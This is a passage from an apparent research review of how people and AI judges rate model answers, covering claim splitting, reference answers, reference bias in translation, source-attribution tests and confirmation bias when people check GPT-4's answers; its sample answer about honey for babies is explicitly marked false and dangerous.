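The splitter can also get the content wrong. *FIZZ* (2024), a method for checking summaries, reports that models often add facts from their own knowledge, and it uses a second model to remove claims that don't follow from the text. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) requires that every extracted claim be true if the text is true, and says the claims should cover everything verifiable in the text. For *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026), two doctors checked 469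 machine-made claims and found 96.4% faithful to the source sentence. Even at that rate, about 31% of ten-claim lists would contain at least one unfaithful claim if errors were independent.

Once a claim's missing context is restored, raters can judge it without seeing the rest of the answer, which may matter a good deal. Niwa and colleagues gave AI judges a claim and the passage that showed whether it was supported, then added the original question and the full answer. The share of claims that one open model, LLM-jp-4, judged supported rose from 54% to 93%, although it was instructed to judge only the claim. The other three open models also became much less accurate, while GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 5 changed comparatively little. The project's human annotators read the full answer, but nobody tested whether it affected their judgments too.

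### One fatal error in ten claims

Suppose a parent asks whether an eight-month-old with a cough can have honey, and a model replies:

"Yes, a little honey is perfectly safe at eight months. It is mostly sugar, and people have used it against coughs for centuries. Most coughs in babies come from viruses, which antibiotics cannot treat, and they usually clear up within a month. Doctors advise against cough medicines at this age. Give her plenty of milk, keep her away from smoke, which can make a cough worse, and get urgent help if she struggles to breathe." The first claim in this sample answer is false and dangerous, because honey can cause infant botulism and should not be given to babies under 12 months.

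| Claim | Verdict | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Honey is safe for an eight-month-old | Not supported | Answers the question |
| Honey is mostly sugar | Supported | Aside |
| People have used honey against coughs for centuries | Supported | Aside |
| Most coughs in babies come from viruses | Supported | Aside |
| Antibiotics cannot treat viruses | Supported | Aside |
| Viral coughs in babies usually clear up within a month | Supported | Aside |
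| Doctors advise against cough medicines for babies | Supported | Aside |
| A baby with a cough needs plenty of milk | Supported | Aside |
| Smoke can make a baby's cough worse | Supported | Aside |
| A baby who struggles to breathe needs urgent help | Supported | Aside |

The first claim is dangerous, because honey can give babies under a year old infant botulism, a rare but serious illness. The answer still scores 90% if the developer averages the claims' scores. An answer that got the first claim right but two of nine asides wrong would score 80%. A reward model trained on these averages would learn to score the dangerous answer higher.

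Real answers contain a similar mix of claims. Niwa and colleagues labelled 1,913 claims from models' answers to questions about misleading information on Japanese social media. Only 25% of the claims answered the question directly, 65% gave related information and the rest were irrelevant. All six AI judges they tested were 4 to 12 percentage points less accurate on the direct claims than on the related ones, though the gap was statistically significant for only three.

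*EvoTrustRAG* uses a stricter rule, under which one unsupported claim flags the whole answer. This rejects the honey answer, but it also rejects the answer with two wrong asides, as if the two were equally bad. The rule also magnifies raters' mistakes. If raters wrongly reject 5% of true claims, an answer with ten true claims passes 60% of the time, and one with 35 passes 17% of the time.

A better rule would reject an answer when a claim that directly answers the question is false, and average the rest. Someone would have to label each claim's role, but that seems to be one of the easier judgements. When two more annotators relabelled 50 of Niwa and colleagues' claims, both matched the original role on 96%.

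### What counts as one claim

The method began with the Pyramid protocol for evaluating summaries, which Nenkova and Passonneau proposed in 2004. Experts break a reference summary into content units, and annotators check which units a new summary contains. Because the units come from the reference summary, the score measures only how much of that content the new summary covers and isn't affected by any false statements it adds.

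Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2024) object in *QAPyramid* that nobody has properly defined a unit, so its content and size vary between annotators. Liu's team, which revised the protocol in 2023, conceded that a practical definition may be impossible. Unit size affects the score. If an annotator split the nine true asides about coughs into fourteen smaller claims, the honey answer's score would rise from 90% to 93% even though its text stayed the same.

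QAPyramid replaces the units with question-and-answer pairs built around each verb. "British firm developed the vaccine" gives one pair about who developed something and another about what they developed. A summary that mentions the vaccine's development but not the firm gets partial credit, whereas the older protocol would give it none. Annotators wrote an average of 17 pairs per reference summary, compared with 11 units in Liu's version. Chance-corrected agreement between annotators on whether a summary contained each item was 0.74, compared with 0.75 for Liu's version, so the more systematic units made scoring finer without making it more consistent.

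More detailed guidelines may not solve the problem either. In *Dissecting Atomic Facts* (2025), people and language models split German administrative documents into facts. Agreement still varied widely after several rounds of revised guidelines, although only three documents had two human annotators.

Min and colleagues split the answer instead of a reference, so FActScore measures how much of what a model wrote is true. They asked three chatbots for biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia pages. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, drafted the list of facts and annotators corrected it. Other annotators then marked each fact as irrelevant, supported by Wikipedia or not supported. Wikipedia supported 42% of the facts from InstructGPT, 58% of those from ChatGPT and 71% of those from the search-based Perplexity, with irrelevant facts counted against the model.

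Each biography cost $4 to annotate, which is 10 to 16 minutes of work at the $15 to $25 an hour that annotators earned. Biographies are unusually cheap to check because annotators can verify most of the facts on one Wikipedia page. Niwa and colleagues paid about $7.50 per claim for three verdicts, with annotators working from up to ten web pages per claim. Their answers averaged 11.3 claims, so an average answer cost about $85. Software can save time by looking up evidence for each claim, but raters then also respond to what the software shows them.

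### LongEval

In *LONGEVAL*, Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) tested whether judging small units makes raters more consistent. They collected judgements of 120 summaries of a little over 200 words, some written by people and the rest by language models. Those from the SQuALITY dataset summarise science fiction stories that average about 5,200 words, and those from the PubMed dataset summarise biomedical articles that average about 3,100. Because the models copied heavily from the PubMed articles, the researchers blocked long copied phrases in half of the models' PubMed summaries and reported that half separately.

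The raters judged faithfulness, meaning whether the source states or clearly implies everything in the summary. In one arrangement, three raters gave each summary an overall score, from 1 to 100 for the stories and on a five-point scale for the articles. In the other, the researchers cut the summaries at conjunctions and punctuation into units that were often single clauses. Three raters marked each unit faithful or unfaithful, and a summary's score was the share of its units marked faithful. The table shows the average standard deviation between raters' scores for the same summary, with all scores converted to a 100-point scale.

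| Dataset | One overall score | Average of unit verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| SQuALITY | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| PubMed | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| PubMed, copying blocked | 11.7 | 9.3 |
| Average | 14.0 | 7.8 |

Lower variance lets a developer draw firmer conclusions from the same number of summaries. On PubMed, the finer judgments reduced the uncertainty in the estimated correlation between automatic metrics and human scores from 0.35 to 0.15. They ranked the summarization systems in the same order as the coarser judgments did.

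Some of the gain may not come from better judgement. The overall scores for the stories came from an earlier project with different raters, so more than the rating method changed. Averaging across units also reduces noise. If raters never opened the source and approved each of 20 units with a probability of 90%, their scores would have a standard deviation of only 6.7 points, about the same as the 6.8 for SQuALITY. Real raters presumably did far better than that, but we can't confirm it from the variance.

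A smaller experiment in LongEval did measure accuracy. The researchers planted errors, such as a changed name or an added negation, in 50 units of story summaries and mixed these with 50 unaltered summaries. Raters judged 93% of the units correctly, taking a median of 41 seconds each. Nobody gave overall scores to the same summaries, so the experiment doesn't show whether judging units finds more errors than judging the whole. Highlighting relevant passages in the source sped up the first few units but left accuracy about the same, at 92%. Raters still found they had to read the whole source.

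### Judging only some of the claims

At 41 seconds per unit, a 20-unit summary takes about 14 minutes, or roughly four summaries an hour. Krishna and colleagues tried to reduce this time by using verdicts on only a random half of the units, with a different sample for each rater. These scores ranked the summaries much as the full scores did (a rank correlation of 0.78 to 0.89), but the standard deviation between raters rose by 30 to 40%. On PubMed, when the sample was 30% of the units or fewer, overall scores were more consistent than the unit-based scores.

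Sampling is riskier when a developer needs to catch a particular error. If m of an answer's N claims are false and a rater judges k at random, the chance that the sample contains none of the false ones is

C(N − m, k) / C(N, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For five claims out of ten, a single false claim escapes with probability 126/252, or 50%. Two false claims both escape with probability 56/252, or about 22%.

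In the honey example, half of the raters who judged five claims would give the answer 100% and the other half 80%. Their average would be 90%, which is correct and good enough for comparing models across many answers. For training, however, the label on each answer matters, and half of the raters would label the dangerous answer as flawless. Krishna and colleagues acknowledge that sampling may miss problems in summaries with few errors, but say this was not a concern because systems at the time made many. The concern grows as models improve. A developer could avoid the worst misses without giving raters more claims to judge by always including the claims that answer the question and sampling only from the asides.

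### Physicians rating whole answers and single sentences

Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *CQA-Eval*, ran a similar comparison on medical answers, using sentences instead of claims. Six physicians rated 300 answers that doctors, GPT-4 or Llama 3.1 had written to real patients' questions, with three physicians rating each answer. The physicians scored some answers whole and others one highlighted sentence at a time, up to six sentences per answer, with the rest of the answer visible. The figures below show chance-corrected agreement on a three-level scale.

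| Quality | Whole answer | Sentence by sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| Communicates risks | 0.24 | 0.43 |

Results for relevance probably worsened because a sentence can be useful to an answer without addressing the question itself. The gain for risks is doubtful because it nearly disappeared when the researchers combined each answer's sentence ratings into one yes-or-no verdict.

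The study also has the most direct evidence about presentation. Physicians scoring whole answers for correctness gave the doctors' answers 0.78 out of 1, GPT-4's 0.92 and Llama's 0.93. Scoring sentence by sentence raised the doctors' answers to 0.99 and GPT-4's to 0.98, and left Llama's at 0.93. The doctors' answers were shorter and plainer, and Bologna and colleagues suspect that raters had been mistaking length and elaboration for correctness, the kind of bias this protocol should reduce. However, raters of whole answers may have been marking down the shorter ones for leaving things out, and the study had no gold labels to show which explanation is right.

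Rating up to six sentences took 460 seconds per answer, compared with 239 seconds for rating the answer as a whole. Rating three sentences took about as long as rating the whole answer, and the scores still correlated above 0.8 with the six-sentence scores.

The high agreement on correctness is weaker evidence than it looks. Randolph's κ, the agreement measure, corrects for chance by assuming that raters spread their verdicts evenly across the scale, but physicians rated nearly every sentence correct. Two raters who each rated 97% of sentences correct at random would agree on about 94% of all sentences, which gives a κ of 0.91 on a three-level scale.

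Bologna and colleagues, the human parts of QAPyramid, and LongEval's main comparison all measured agreement, not accuracy. Min and colleagues also reported agreement, which was 88% to 96% on the biographies that two annotators checked. When they examined 30 of the Perplexity facts marked unsupported, they found that three were annotators' mistakes. Agreement on single claims is not always high. For *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), two researchers independently labelled 300 claims and agreed on 78% to 84%, depending on the label, with chance-corrected agreement of 0.50 to 0.64. They deliberately included many claims that an automatic checker had rejected, which probably made the task harder than usual. None of these studies compared people's accuracy on whole answers with their accuracy on separate claims.

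### Splitting the answer or the reference

*Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) makes that comparison for AI judges. Up to four judges decided whether a reference text fully supported an answer, partly supported it or did not support it. Correct but incomplete answers counted as partly supported. The judges split the answer into claims, split the reference into claims and looked for each one in the answer, or gave an overall verdict. The ranges in the table are across judges.

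| Test set | Flaw in the bad answers | Splitting the answer | Overall verdict | Splitting the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 96.3–97.8% | 93.0–97.0% | 95.5–98.5% |
| ASQA | Missing content | 55.0–77.8% | 69.8–85.0% | 86.8–97.5% |
| QAMPARI | Missing content | 92.8–97.5% | 99.3–99.8% | 99.5–99.8% |

Splitting the answer helped slightly with misconceptions, and the improvement was significant for two of the four judges. It did worst when the flaw was an omission. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions that need several answers, GPT-4.1 recognized only 16% of half-complete answers as partial when it split the answer, probably because a list of an answer's claims doesn't show what the answer leaves out. In a smaller test, asking the judge to consider completeness did not eliminate this problem. Splitting the reference, as the Pyramid protocol did in 2004,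 gives the judge a list of what the answer should contain. On ASQA, splitting the reference used about 28% more tokens than an overall verdict.

Zhang's labels favour this result because the incomplete answers were the first halves of the benchmark's own answers. When Zhang relabelled 60 answers by hand, nine of the half-complete ones counted as fully supported because nothing in them was false. Under the new labels, splitting the answer beat the overall verdict by one or two answers for each of three judges, and splitting the reference came last. The choice of method therefore depends on whether the developer wants to penalize omissions. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods in fact-checking, also describes the evidence on claim splitting as mixed, because the noise it adds offsets the gains in accuracy.

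### When every claim is true

An answer can pass every claim check and still mislead. Suppose the parent had instead read: "Honey can relieve children's coughs. It is cheap, and you don't need a prescription." All three claims are true, so the answer scores 100%. But it leaves out the warning about babies, so a parent who asked about an eight-month-old will reasonably conclude that they can give the baby honey.

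Min and colleagues give a milder example, a biography of Mary I of England that records her exclusion from the succession but not how she regained her place. They also warn that FActScore may not suit writing that deceives by implication. *SoK* makes the general point that splitting a text can preserve its truth but not what it implies. The splitter can keep a stated claim that crime fell because of a new mayor, so that a rater can check it. But if the answer says only that the mayor took office and crime fell, many readers will infer a causal claim that isn't on the rater's list.

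Scoring each claim separately also misses emphasis. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026), which studied AI agents discussing news articles, notes that losing caveats or counterevidence can make the remaining facts misleading, even if many facts survive. An answer that gives five true benefits of a drug and one true side effect gets the same score regardless of the order of these claims or how much space each one gets.

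Bologna and colleagues recommend rating correctness sentence by sentence and relevance for the whole answer. Asking raters whether the whole answer misleads would catch some of these cases, but it would also expose them to the polished writing again. Evaluators could instead write down the conclusion a reader would draw, here "an eight-month-old can safely have honey", and add it to the list of claims. This adds only one verdict, but someone has to notice the implication.

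## Giving raters a reference answer

With a list of claims, raters know what to check, but they still have to find out whether each claim is true. A reference answer, prepared in advance as the standard of correctness, saves them much of that checking. Raters judge whether an answer agrees with the reference instead of whether it convinces them. Polish should then matter less, because raters rely on it mostly when facts are slow to check, and they can compare two short texts in seconds.

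### One question with an answer key

Suppose a user asks which metal has the highest melting point, and the reference reads "Tungsten, at about 3,420 °C".

| Answer | Hurried rater without the reference | Same rater with the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Titanium has the highest melting point of any metal, which is why engineers trust it in the hottest parts of jet engines. | Right | Wrong |
| pretty sure its tungsten?? 3400 something C | Unsure | Right |
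| Wolfram. | Unsure | Wrong, unless the rater knows that wolfram is another name for tungsten |
| Tungsten, which is why Edison chose it for his first successful light bulb. | Right | Right, although Edison used carbon |

In the first two rows, the reference has the intended effect, and the rater rejects the confident wrong answer and accepts the clumsy right one. In the third row, the reference leads the rater to reject a right answer. In the fourth, the reference doesn't mention Edison, so the rater still has to judge the claim about him by how plausible it sounds.

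The grading instructions in *Judging the Judges* (2024) cover most of these cases. Graders compared a model's answer with a set of reference answers and counted it as correct if it meant the same as any of them. They had to ignore wordiness and reject answers that were too vague. Extra information was acceptable unless it was wrong. That rule is hard to follow when the references don't cover the extra information. Graders who lacked the knowledge to decide could mark an answer "maybe correct" or "maybe incorrect" for further review.

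Grading short answers against a reference can be very fast. For *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), three students made 10,800 correctness judgements between them in about six hours each, with high agreement. Each student averaged one judgement every six seconds, which they could hardly have managed without an answer key. Scoring on a scale is harder. In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024), 15 Korean speakers scored models' answers from 1 to 5, using a rubric and a reference answer that represented a 5. Two raters gave the same answer the same score only 52.2% of the time, and 17.1% of the time they were more than two points apart. They agreed most on the worst answers. Even with the reference, raters had to decide how far a different answer fell short of a 5. Neither result includes a comparison with raters who had no reference, so neither shows how much the reference helped.

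### Summaries scored with and without a reference

Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, made that comparison for news summaries. Their dataset, RoSE, contains about 22,000 scored summaries from 28 systems, and QAPyramid later refined their protocol.

Like the Pyramid protocol, theirs scores a summary by f, the share of the reference's content units that it contains. The researchers wrote one unit for the main statement of each reference sentence and more for its other facts. "A Spanish cyclist won Sunday's race in Nice" might give "A cyclist won a race", "The cyclist is Spanish", "The race was on Sunday" and "The race was in Nice". Crowd workers did the matching. Because a longer summary can match more units simply by including more, the researchers also calculated a length-adjusted score:

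f × e^(min(0, (1 − L/R)/α))

L and R are the word counts of the summary and the reference, and α sets the strength of the penalty. With α set arbitrarily at 2, a summary that contains half the units but is 50% longer than its reference scores 0.39 instead of 0.50.

The same pool of crowd workers also used three simpler 1-to-5 ratings to score 12 systems' summaries of 100 articles. They rated how much they liked a summary without seeing the article, how well it covered the article's important points, and how similar it was to the reference. The correlations below compare the systems' average scores. The agreement figure for content units comes from the full dataset, and their correlations use the length-adjusted score.

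| What raters judged | Agreement between raters | Correlation with length | Correlation with liking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liking, without the article | 0.35 | 0.83 | – |
| Coverage of the article | 0.22 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Similarity to the reference | 0.27 | −0.55 | −0.06 |
| Content units from the reference | 0.75 | −0.30 | 0.05 |

Raters ranked the systems almost identically whether or not they had seen the article. Those who had seen it were supposed to check coverage, but they seem mostly to have reported which summaries they liked, and they liked long ones. Among four raters examined more closely, a rater's coverage scores correlated at 0.40 with that rater's own liking scores, but at only 0.19 with other raters' coverage scores for the same summaries.

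When raters had a reference answer, their scores were no longer linked to how much they liked the response, which is good evidence that a reference can keep general taste out of the scores. But agreement between raters barely improved until they were given yes-or-no questions about single units.

It is less clear whether the new scores were better. In a smaller comparison of four systems, GPT-3 scored highest for coverage (3.76) and lowest for similarity to the reference (2.74). Raters gave the reference summaries themselves only 2.94 for coverage, lower than any of the four systems. Two of the other systems had also trained on summaries like the references, while GPT-3 had not. GPT-3 may therefore have scored low on similarity because it wrote a different kind of summary, not because polish had inflated its coverage score. There were no gold labels to show which explanation was right.

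### Highlighting the source instead

*HIGHRES* (Hardy, Narayan and Vlachos, 2019) replaced the reference with highlights in the source. For each of 50 BBC articles, ten crowd workers each highlighted up to 30 words they considered important. Other raters then saw the article with these passages coloured, darker where more people had chosen them, and scored summaries from 1 to 100 on whether they contained all the important information and nothing else. Because the highlights don't depend on any summary, developers can reuse them to evaluate new systems.

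The researchers compared two summarization systems this way, and also had raters use the plain article or a reference summary. The table shows the better system's lead in points.

| Raters compared the summary with | Lead on "only important information" | Lead on "all important information" |
|---|---|---|
| The highlighted article | 6.5 | 5.5 |
| The plain article | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| A reference summary | 2.5 | −1.8 |

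Hardy and colleagues take the larger lead as a sign that highlights reveal differences that a reference hides. In one of their examples, both systems mention details of a Scottish weather warning that are in the article but missing from the reference. But the leading system was also much more fluent (69.5 against 55.2 out of 100), so the lead may instead have shrunk because the reference kept fluency out of the scores.

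The highlighters agreed poorly about what mattered (chance-corrected agreement was 0.19). Highlighting also requires a source document that contains the answer, and raters of chatbot answers often don't have one.

### Right answers that differ from the reference

Reference bias is the tendency to reward answers for resembling the reference and to mark down correct answers that differ from it. Most of the evidence comes from machine translation, where a sentence can have many good translations. Researchers disagree about how strong the bias is in human raters.

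Fomicheva and Specia (2016), in *Reference Bias in Monolingual Machine Translation Evaluation*, had 20 English speakers score the same 100 machine translations from Chinese. The raters worked in four groups of five, each with a different professional translation as the reference. They scored from 1 to 5 how much of the reference's meaning the machine translation expressed. The study used sentences whose machine translations resembled some references much more than others, which should make any bias easier to detect. The groups' average scores ranged from 1.98 to 2.74. Raters with the same reference agreed slightly more than raters with different ones (0.197 against 0.163, corrected for chance).

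One machine translation, "But all this is beyond the control of you", scored 3.4 against the reference "But all this is beyond your control" and 2.0 against "However, not everything is up to you to decide". "Not everything is up to you" is a weaker claim than "all this is beyond your control", though Fomicheva and Specia say that the references carry the same message. The raters given the second reference therefore had reason to give a low score. They were following their instructions, and the fault was in the reference.

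Ma, Graham and colleagues (2017), in *Further Investigation into Reference Bias in Monolingual Evaluation of Machine Translation*, found several statistical errors in this analysis. With the errors corrected, the difference in agreement was no longer significant. They also dismissed the difference in average scores, because individual raters with the same reference could differ by as much as 0.97 points, more than the 0.76 between groups. That objection seems too strong, because it compares individuals with averages of five people, which vary less. Judging by the spread within each group, differences in raters' leniency alone would typically put the highest and lowest group averages about 0.3 points apart. The choice of reference probably affected the scores, though the groups were small.

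Ma and colleagues' own experiment is more reassuring. Crowd workers scored the 100 translations against an ordinary reference and, in a separate run, against a corrected version of the machine's own translation. The corrected version should differ only where the machine was wrong, so a good translation couldn't lose points for its wording. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.89, and at 0.85 for another 70 translations from English to Spanish. BLEU, an automatic metric that counts matching words and phrases, managed only 0.40 and 0.59. (Because the scores were standardized, the experiment would miss a reference that lowered every score equally.)

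In each set, one translation scored well against its corrected version but poorly against the ordinary reference. In the first case, the reference contained a mistake. In the second, the machine translated "a straightforward man" as a simple man, while the reference translated it as a sincere one, and both are defensible. So raters seem to tolerate different wording fairly well, but they can still misjudge a translation when the reference is mistaken or uses another valid meaning.

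Reference bias may also have contributed to a well-known claim that machine translation had matched human translation. At WMT 2019, an annual translation contest, raters scored a machine's German-to-English translations about as highly as a human translator's when they compared each with a second human translation, the reference. For *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (Toral, 2020), two professional translators and one non-translator ranked all three versions of 317 sentences against the German. Both professionals preferred the human translation to the machine's (46% to 34% and 57% to 35%, with the rest tied). They also preferred it to the reference, which was much closer in wording to the machine's version. Toral infers that reference bias contributed to the contest result and advises against reference-based human scoring.

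The experiment does not isolate the effect of the reference, though. The non-translator, who had no reference either, preferred the machine's version by 66% to 19%. Since many of the contest's raters were crowd workers, inexperience could also explain why they scored the machine so highly.

### References that are worse than the answers

A reference answer works as a standard only if it is better than most of the answers judged against it. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, show that we can no longer assume this in translation. At recent WMT contests, annotators marked errors in the human references as well as in the mach ​ines' output. The human reference came first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of three in 2024. Across the nine language pairs, between 19% and 87% of reference segments contained at least one error.

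REBEAL tests automatic metrics, not human raters. Kim and colleagues damaged references in seven ways, such as adding a false sentence or swapping a name, and checked whether an unchanged translation's score fell as it should. Their main finding is that metrics fail to detect swapped names. This result needs checking, because one metric that measures overlapping characters scored translations higher against the damaged reference in 98% of cases, by an average of 43 points. Changing a name should normally reduce the overlap. GPT-5.5 produced the references with swapped names, so they may have differed from the originals in more than the names. The paper also cites Ma and colleagues as evidence of reference bias, but they found no significant evidence of it.

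The contest results matter more for human raters. Suppose that 95% of references are right, that raters follow them perfectly, and that a wrong answer never matches a wrong reference. If mistakes in answers and references are independent, 1,000 ratings would include the following rejections:

| Model's answers that are right | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers rejected | Share of rejections that are mistaken |
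|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 35 | 300 | 10% |
| 90% | 45 | 100 | 31% |
| 98% | 49 | 20 | 71% |

The same set of references becomes less useful as the model improves. Difficult questions probably cause mistakes in both the answers and the references, which would reduce the number of right answers that raters reject. But if an answer and its reference contain the same mistake, raters will approve a wrong answer.

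### Making references less rigid

Developers can give raters several references and accept an answer that matches any of them. Adding "wolfram" to the melting-point reference would fix the third row of the table. Extra references help less if they share a flaw. *Same Output, Different Gold* (2026) scored the same annotators' work against two sets of gold labels. Switching sets moved one annotator's score by 7.6 points in Hindi but by only 0.8 in Swedish, where both sets favoured that annotator. *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent* (2020) found that more references didn't make BLEU agree better with people about high-quality translations. That test didn't give references to human raters, who can recognize a paraphrase that BLEU would miss.

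A list of required points removes the reference's wording altogether. For the melting-point question, raters would check that the answer names tungsten or wolfram and that it names no other metal as the record holder. Without the second check, "tungsten or titanium" would pass. Such a list is similar to RoSE's content units, which had by far the highest agreement of the four protocols. But a list written from one model answer can still leave out good points, and an explanation that takes a different approach may match few items.

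The third option is to show the reference only after raters have given a first verdict. If a rater approves an answer that the reference contradicts, either the rater missed an error or the reference is wrong, and someone can investigate. The closest evidence comes from *Context-Aware Monolingual Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Picinini and Castilho, 2025). Four professional translators rated machine translations without the original text, then again a week later with it. Average ratings hardly changed (3.7 and 3.8 out of 5 for one set), and the researchers judged that 98% of the reported errors were detectable without the original.

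The translators may still have missed errors in the first round, since one reported six then and 17 in the second. Bad translations also often contain odd grammar or inconsistent terms, whereas a fluent false answer may give no such clue. The second verdict would probably add more for chatbot answers, but a rater who had already approved a persuasive answer might be reluctant to change their verdict.

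For factual questions, a list of required points looks like the best default. Delayed references are more useful on a sample of items, to find bad references without collecting two verdicts on every item.

### Who writes the reference

One person has to write each reference, and another should check it. Liu and colleagues spent more than 150 hours on in-house annotation for about 2,500 reference summaries. If most of that time went into writing content units, each summary took around three and a half minutes. Those summaries already existed, so a specialist who has to research and write a reference from scratch will need much longer.

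Writing a reference answer saves time when many ratings share it. If writing and checking one takes 30 minutes and cuts each rating from three minutes to one, it takes more than 15 ratings to save time overall. A benchmark that tests dozens of models will easily collect that many per prompt, but training data often won't, because two answers per prompt, each rated by three people, give only six ratings. The reference could still be worth the extra time if it makes the verdicts more accurate.

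Some questions cannot have a usable reference answer. Many good poems or business plans could answer the same prompt, and a single example would mostly teach raters to favour similar ones. The problem is worse when nobody yet knows the answer. For an unsolved problem in mathematics, an accurate reference could state only that no proof has been found, and a rater who followed it would have to reject the first correct proof along with the false ones. If the reference were an expert's best guess, raters would approve answers that repeated the guess and reject any that improved on it. On questions like these, raters have to check the answer's reasoning and evidence directly.

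## Requiring raters to check the sources

When no reference answer exists, a developer can require raters to check an answer against its sources before approving it. The rater opens the source, finds the relevant passage, and decides whether it supports the claim. A confident tone should matter less because the verdict depends on a text that the answering model didn't write.

People rarely check sources unless they have to, as Ding and colleagues found with their chatbot users. Those who checked a citation trusted the reply less, and people trusted replies with random citations they had checked no more than replies with no citations. But users may have checked because they already doubted the reply, so this is only weak evidence that checking makes people more critical.

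### The "according to" test

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) sets out a careful version of this procedure, called Attributable to Identified Sources. A statement passes if the rater would agree with the sentence "According to the source, [statement]." In the paper's running example, a chatbot names George Harrison's first solo album, and the user asks how old he was when it came out. The chatbot replies, "He was 25 years old." The source is a short biography that gives Harrison's birth date as February 1943 and the album's release date as November 1968.

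The rater first sees the conversation without the source and decides whether the reply is clear. This reply is clear because "he" can only be Harrison. A reply of "It was 25" would fail. The rater then sees the source and considers whether it is accurate to say "According to the biography, George Harrison was 25 when the album came out." It is, though confirming this takes a little arithmetic. Rashkin and colleagues found it crucial to hide the source at first, since raters who can see it may use it to fill the gaps in a vague answer.

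A reply counts as supported only if the source backs everything it says. If the chatbot had added that this was the first solo album by any of the Beatles, the whole reply would fail, because the biography doesn't say so. Misleading wording, missing context and small changes of detail also count as failures. Judging the whole reply can catch errors that checking each claim separately would miss, such as a summary that reports two real events in the wrong order.

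The test measures only whether the source supports the claim, so the claim about the Beatles fails even if it is true, and a false claim passes if the source contains the same mistake. Developers therefore need a separate judgement of whether the source is reliable.

The researchers trained nine full-time annotators, who applied the test to four datasets and gave five verdicts per answer. In one question-answering dataset, the annotators found full support for 87% to 88% of the clear answers when models trained on the task could read the source, but for only 22% to 25% when they could not. The verdicts therefore depended on content, but the experiment didn't vary tone, so it doesn't show whether polish also affected them. The test is also strict. Only 54% of the journalists' summaries in a news dataset passed, as did only 16% of the human replies in a set of conversations about Wikipedia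 topics.

Chance-corrected agreement between annotators on whether sources supported claims was 0.69 to 0.79, depending on the dataset. On two samples of 50 answers, their agreement with two of the researchers was lower, at 0.54 and 0.61, mainly because the annotators were more lenient about vague cases. For example, they accepted a source that mentioned only "Mayer" as support for a claim about John Mayer.

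### Twenty minutes of research

Rashkin and colleagues gave their annotators the right document. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, studied the harder case, in which people have to find the evidence themselves. They hired 106 UK freelancers to each answer 48 two-choice questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation into Lojban, a constructed language. For each question, participants first gave the probability that each option was right. They then read GPT-4's argument for one option and revised their probabilities. After about 20 minutes of online research without AI tools, they revised them again. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. It was right on 36 of the 48 questions (75%).

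About half of the participants also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written for each item to help people check its answer. In an example from the extended version of the paper, two Lojban translations of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry" differ in a single verb. The first two research questions directed participants to look up those verbs, which was directly relevant. The last directed them to look for idioms that might affect the translation, which could have used up much of the 20 minutes.

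Participants with this guidance answered 73% of questions correctly, and those without it 74% (p = 0.19). Someone who always sided with GPT-4 would have scored 75%. The reported spread of scores suggests that the guidance changed accuracy by between −3 and +1 percentage points, so it probably had no large benefit in this setting. Part of the problem was the quality of the guidance. For the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, specialists judged that on average only 39% of the research questions in the guidance were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

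The researchers recruited in two waves. In the first, people with guidance did significantly worse than those without it (72% against 74%). For the second, the researchers revised the instructions and added a $15 bonus for each correct answer, and the two groups did not differ significantly (75% against 74%).

More worryingly, people in both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research than before, even when those answers were wrong. Their confidence rose more for right answers than for wrong ones, so the research had some value. The guidance made people less confident in right answers but did not make them more suspicious of wrong ones.

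### How a search can confirm a mistake

Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek out and favour information that fits one's existing beliefs. The participants initially believed that GPT-4 was probably right. A wrong answer usually contains many true statements, and each one that a search confirms can make the conclusion seem more credible. Many participants also counted it as support when they found no contrary evidence. One wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided."

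A rater who looks for errors and finds none can reasonably become somewhat more confident. Suppose a rater is 75% sure of an answer (odds of 3 to 1), and 20 minutes of research exposes one in five wrong answers and never casts doubt on a right one. Finding no error should then multiply the odds by 1/0.8, giving 3.75 to 1, or 79%. The rater will become slightly more confident in four out of five wrong answers. In the fifth, the rater will find the error and confidence will drop sharply, say to 1%.

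Recchia and colleagues measured confidence in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. On that scale, the four small rises in this example are 0.22 each and the one fall is 5.69, so average confidence in the five wrong answers drops by 0.96. If the rater instead believes that research would expose four errors in five, a search that finds nothing multiplies the odds by 5 and raises confidence to 94%. Average confidence in the same five answers then rises by 0.15.

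If people weigh their evidence correctly, their average confidence in wrong answers, measured this way, can rise only by chance. The increase therefore suggests that participants overestimated how much their searches would reveal. Twelve wrong answers are a small sample, though, and the increase alone doesn't show whether participants also searched selectively.

Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) report from five experiments, in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, that searching online to evaluate news stories can raise belief in false ones by about 20%, mainly among people whose searches return low-quality results. By contrast, *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube* (2023) found that searching lowered the credibility that 104 viewers gave to misleading videos, from 2.2 to 1.9 on its index. Those viewers seem to have doubted the videos from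 the start, so a search that confirmed their first impressions would have made them more accurate.

Recchia and colleagues limit the null result on guidance to the simple protocols and settings they tested, with two-choice questions and non-specialist judges. They say it reveals little about better methods of helping people supervise AI systems, and that confirmation bias may be weaker when answers are easier to evaluate. Both groups did research, so the experiment also does not compare research with no research.

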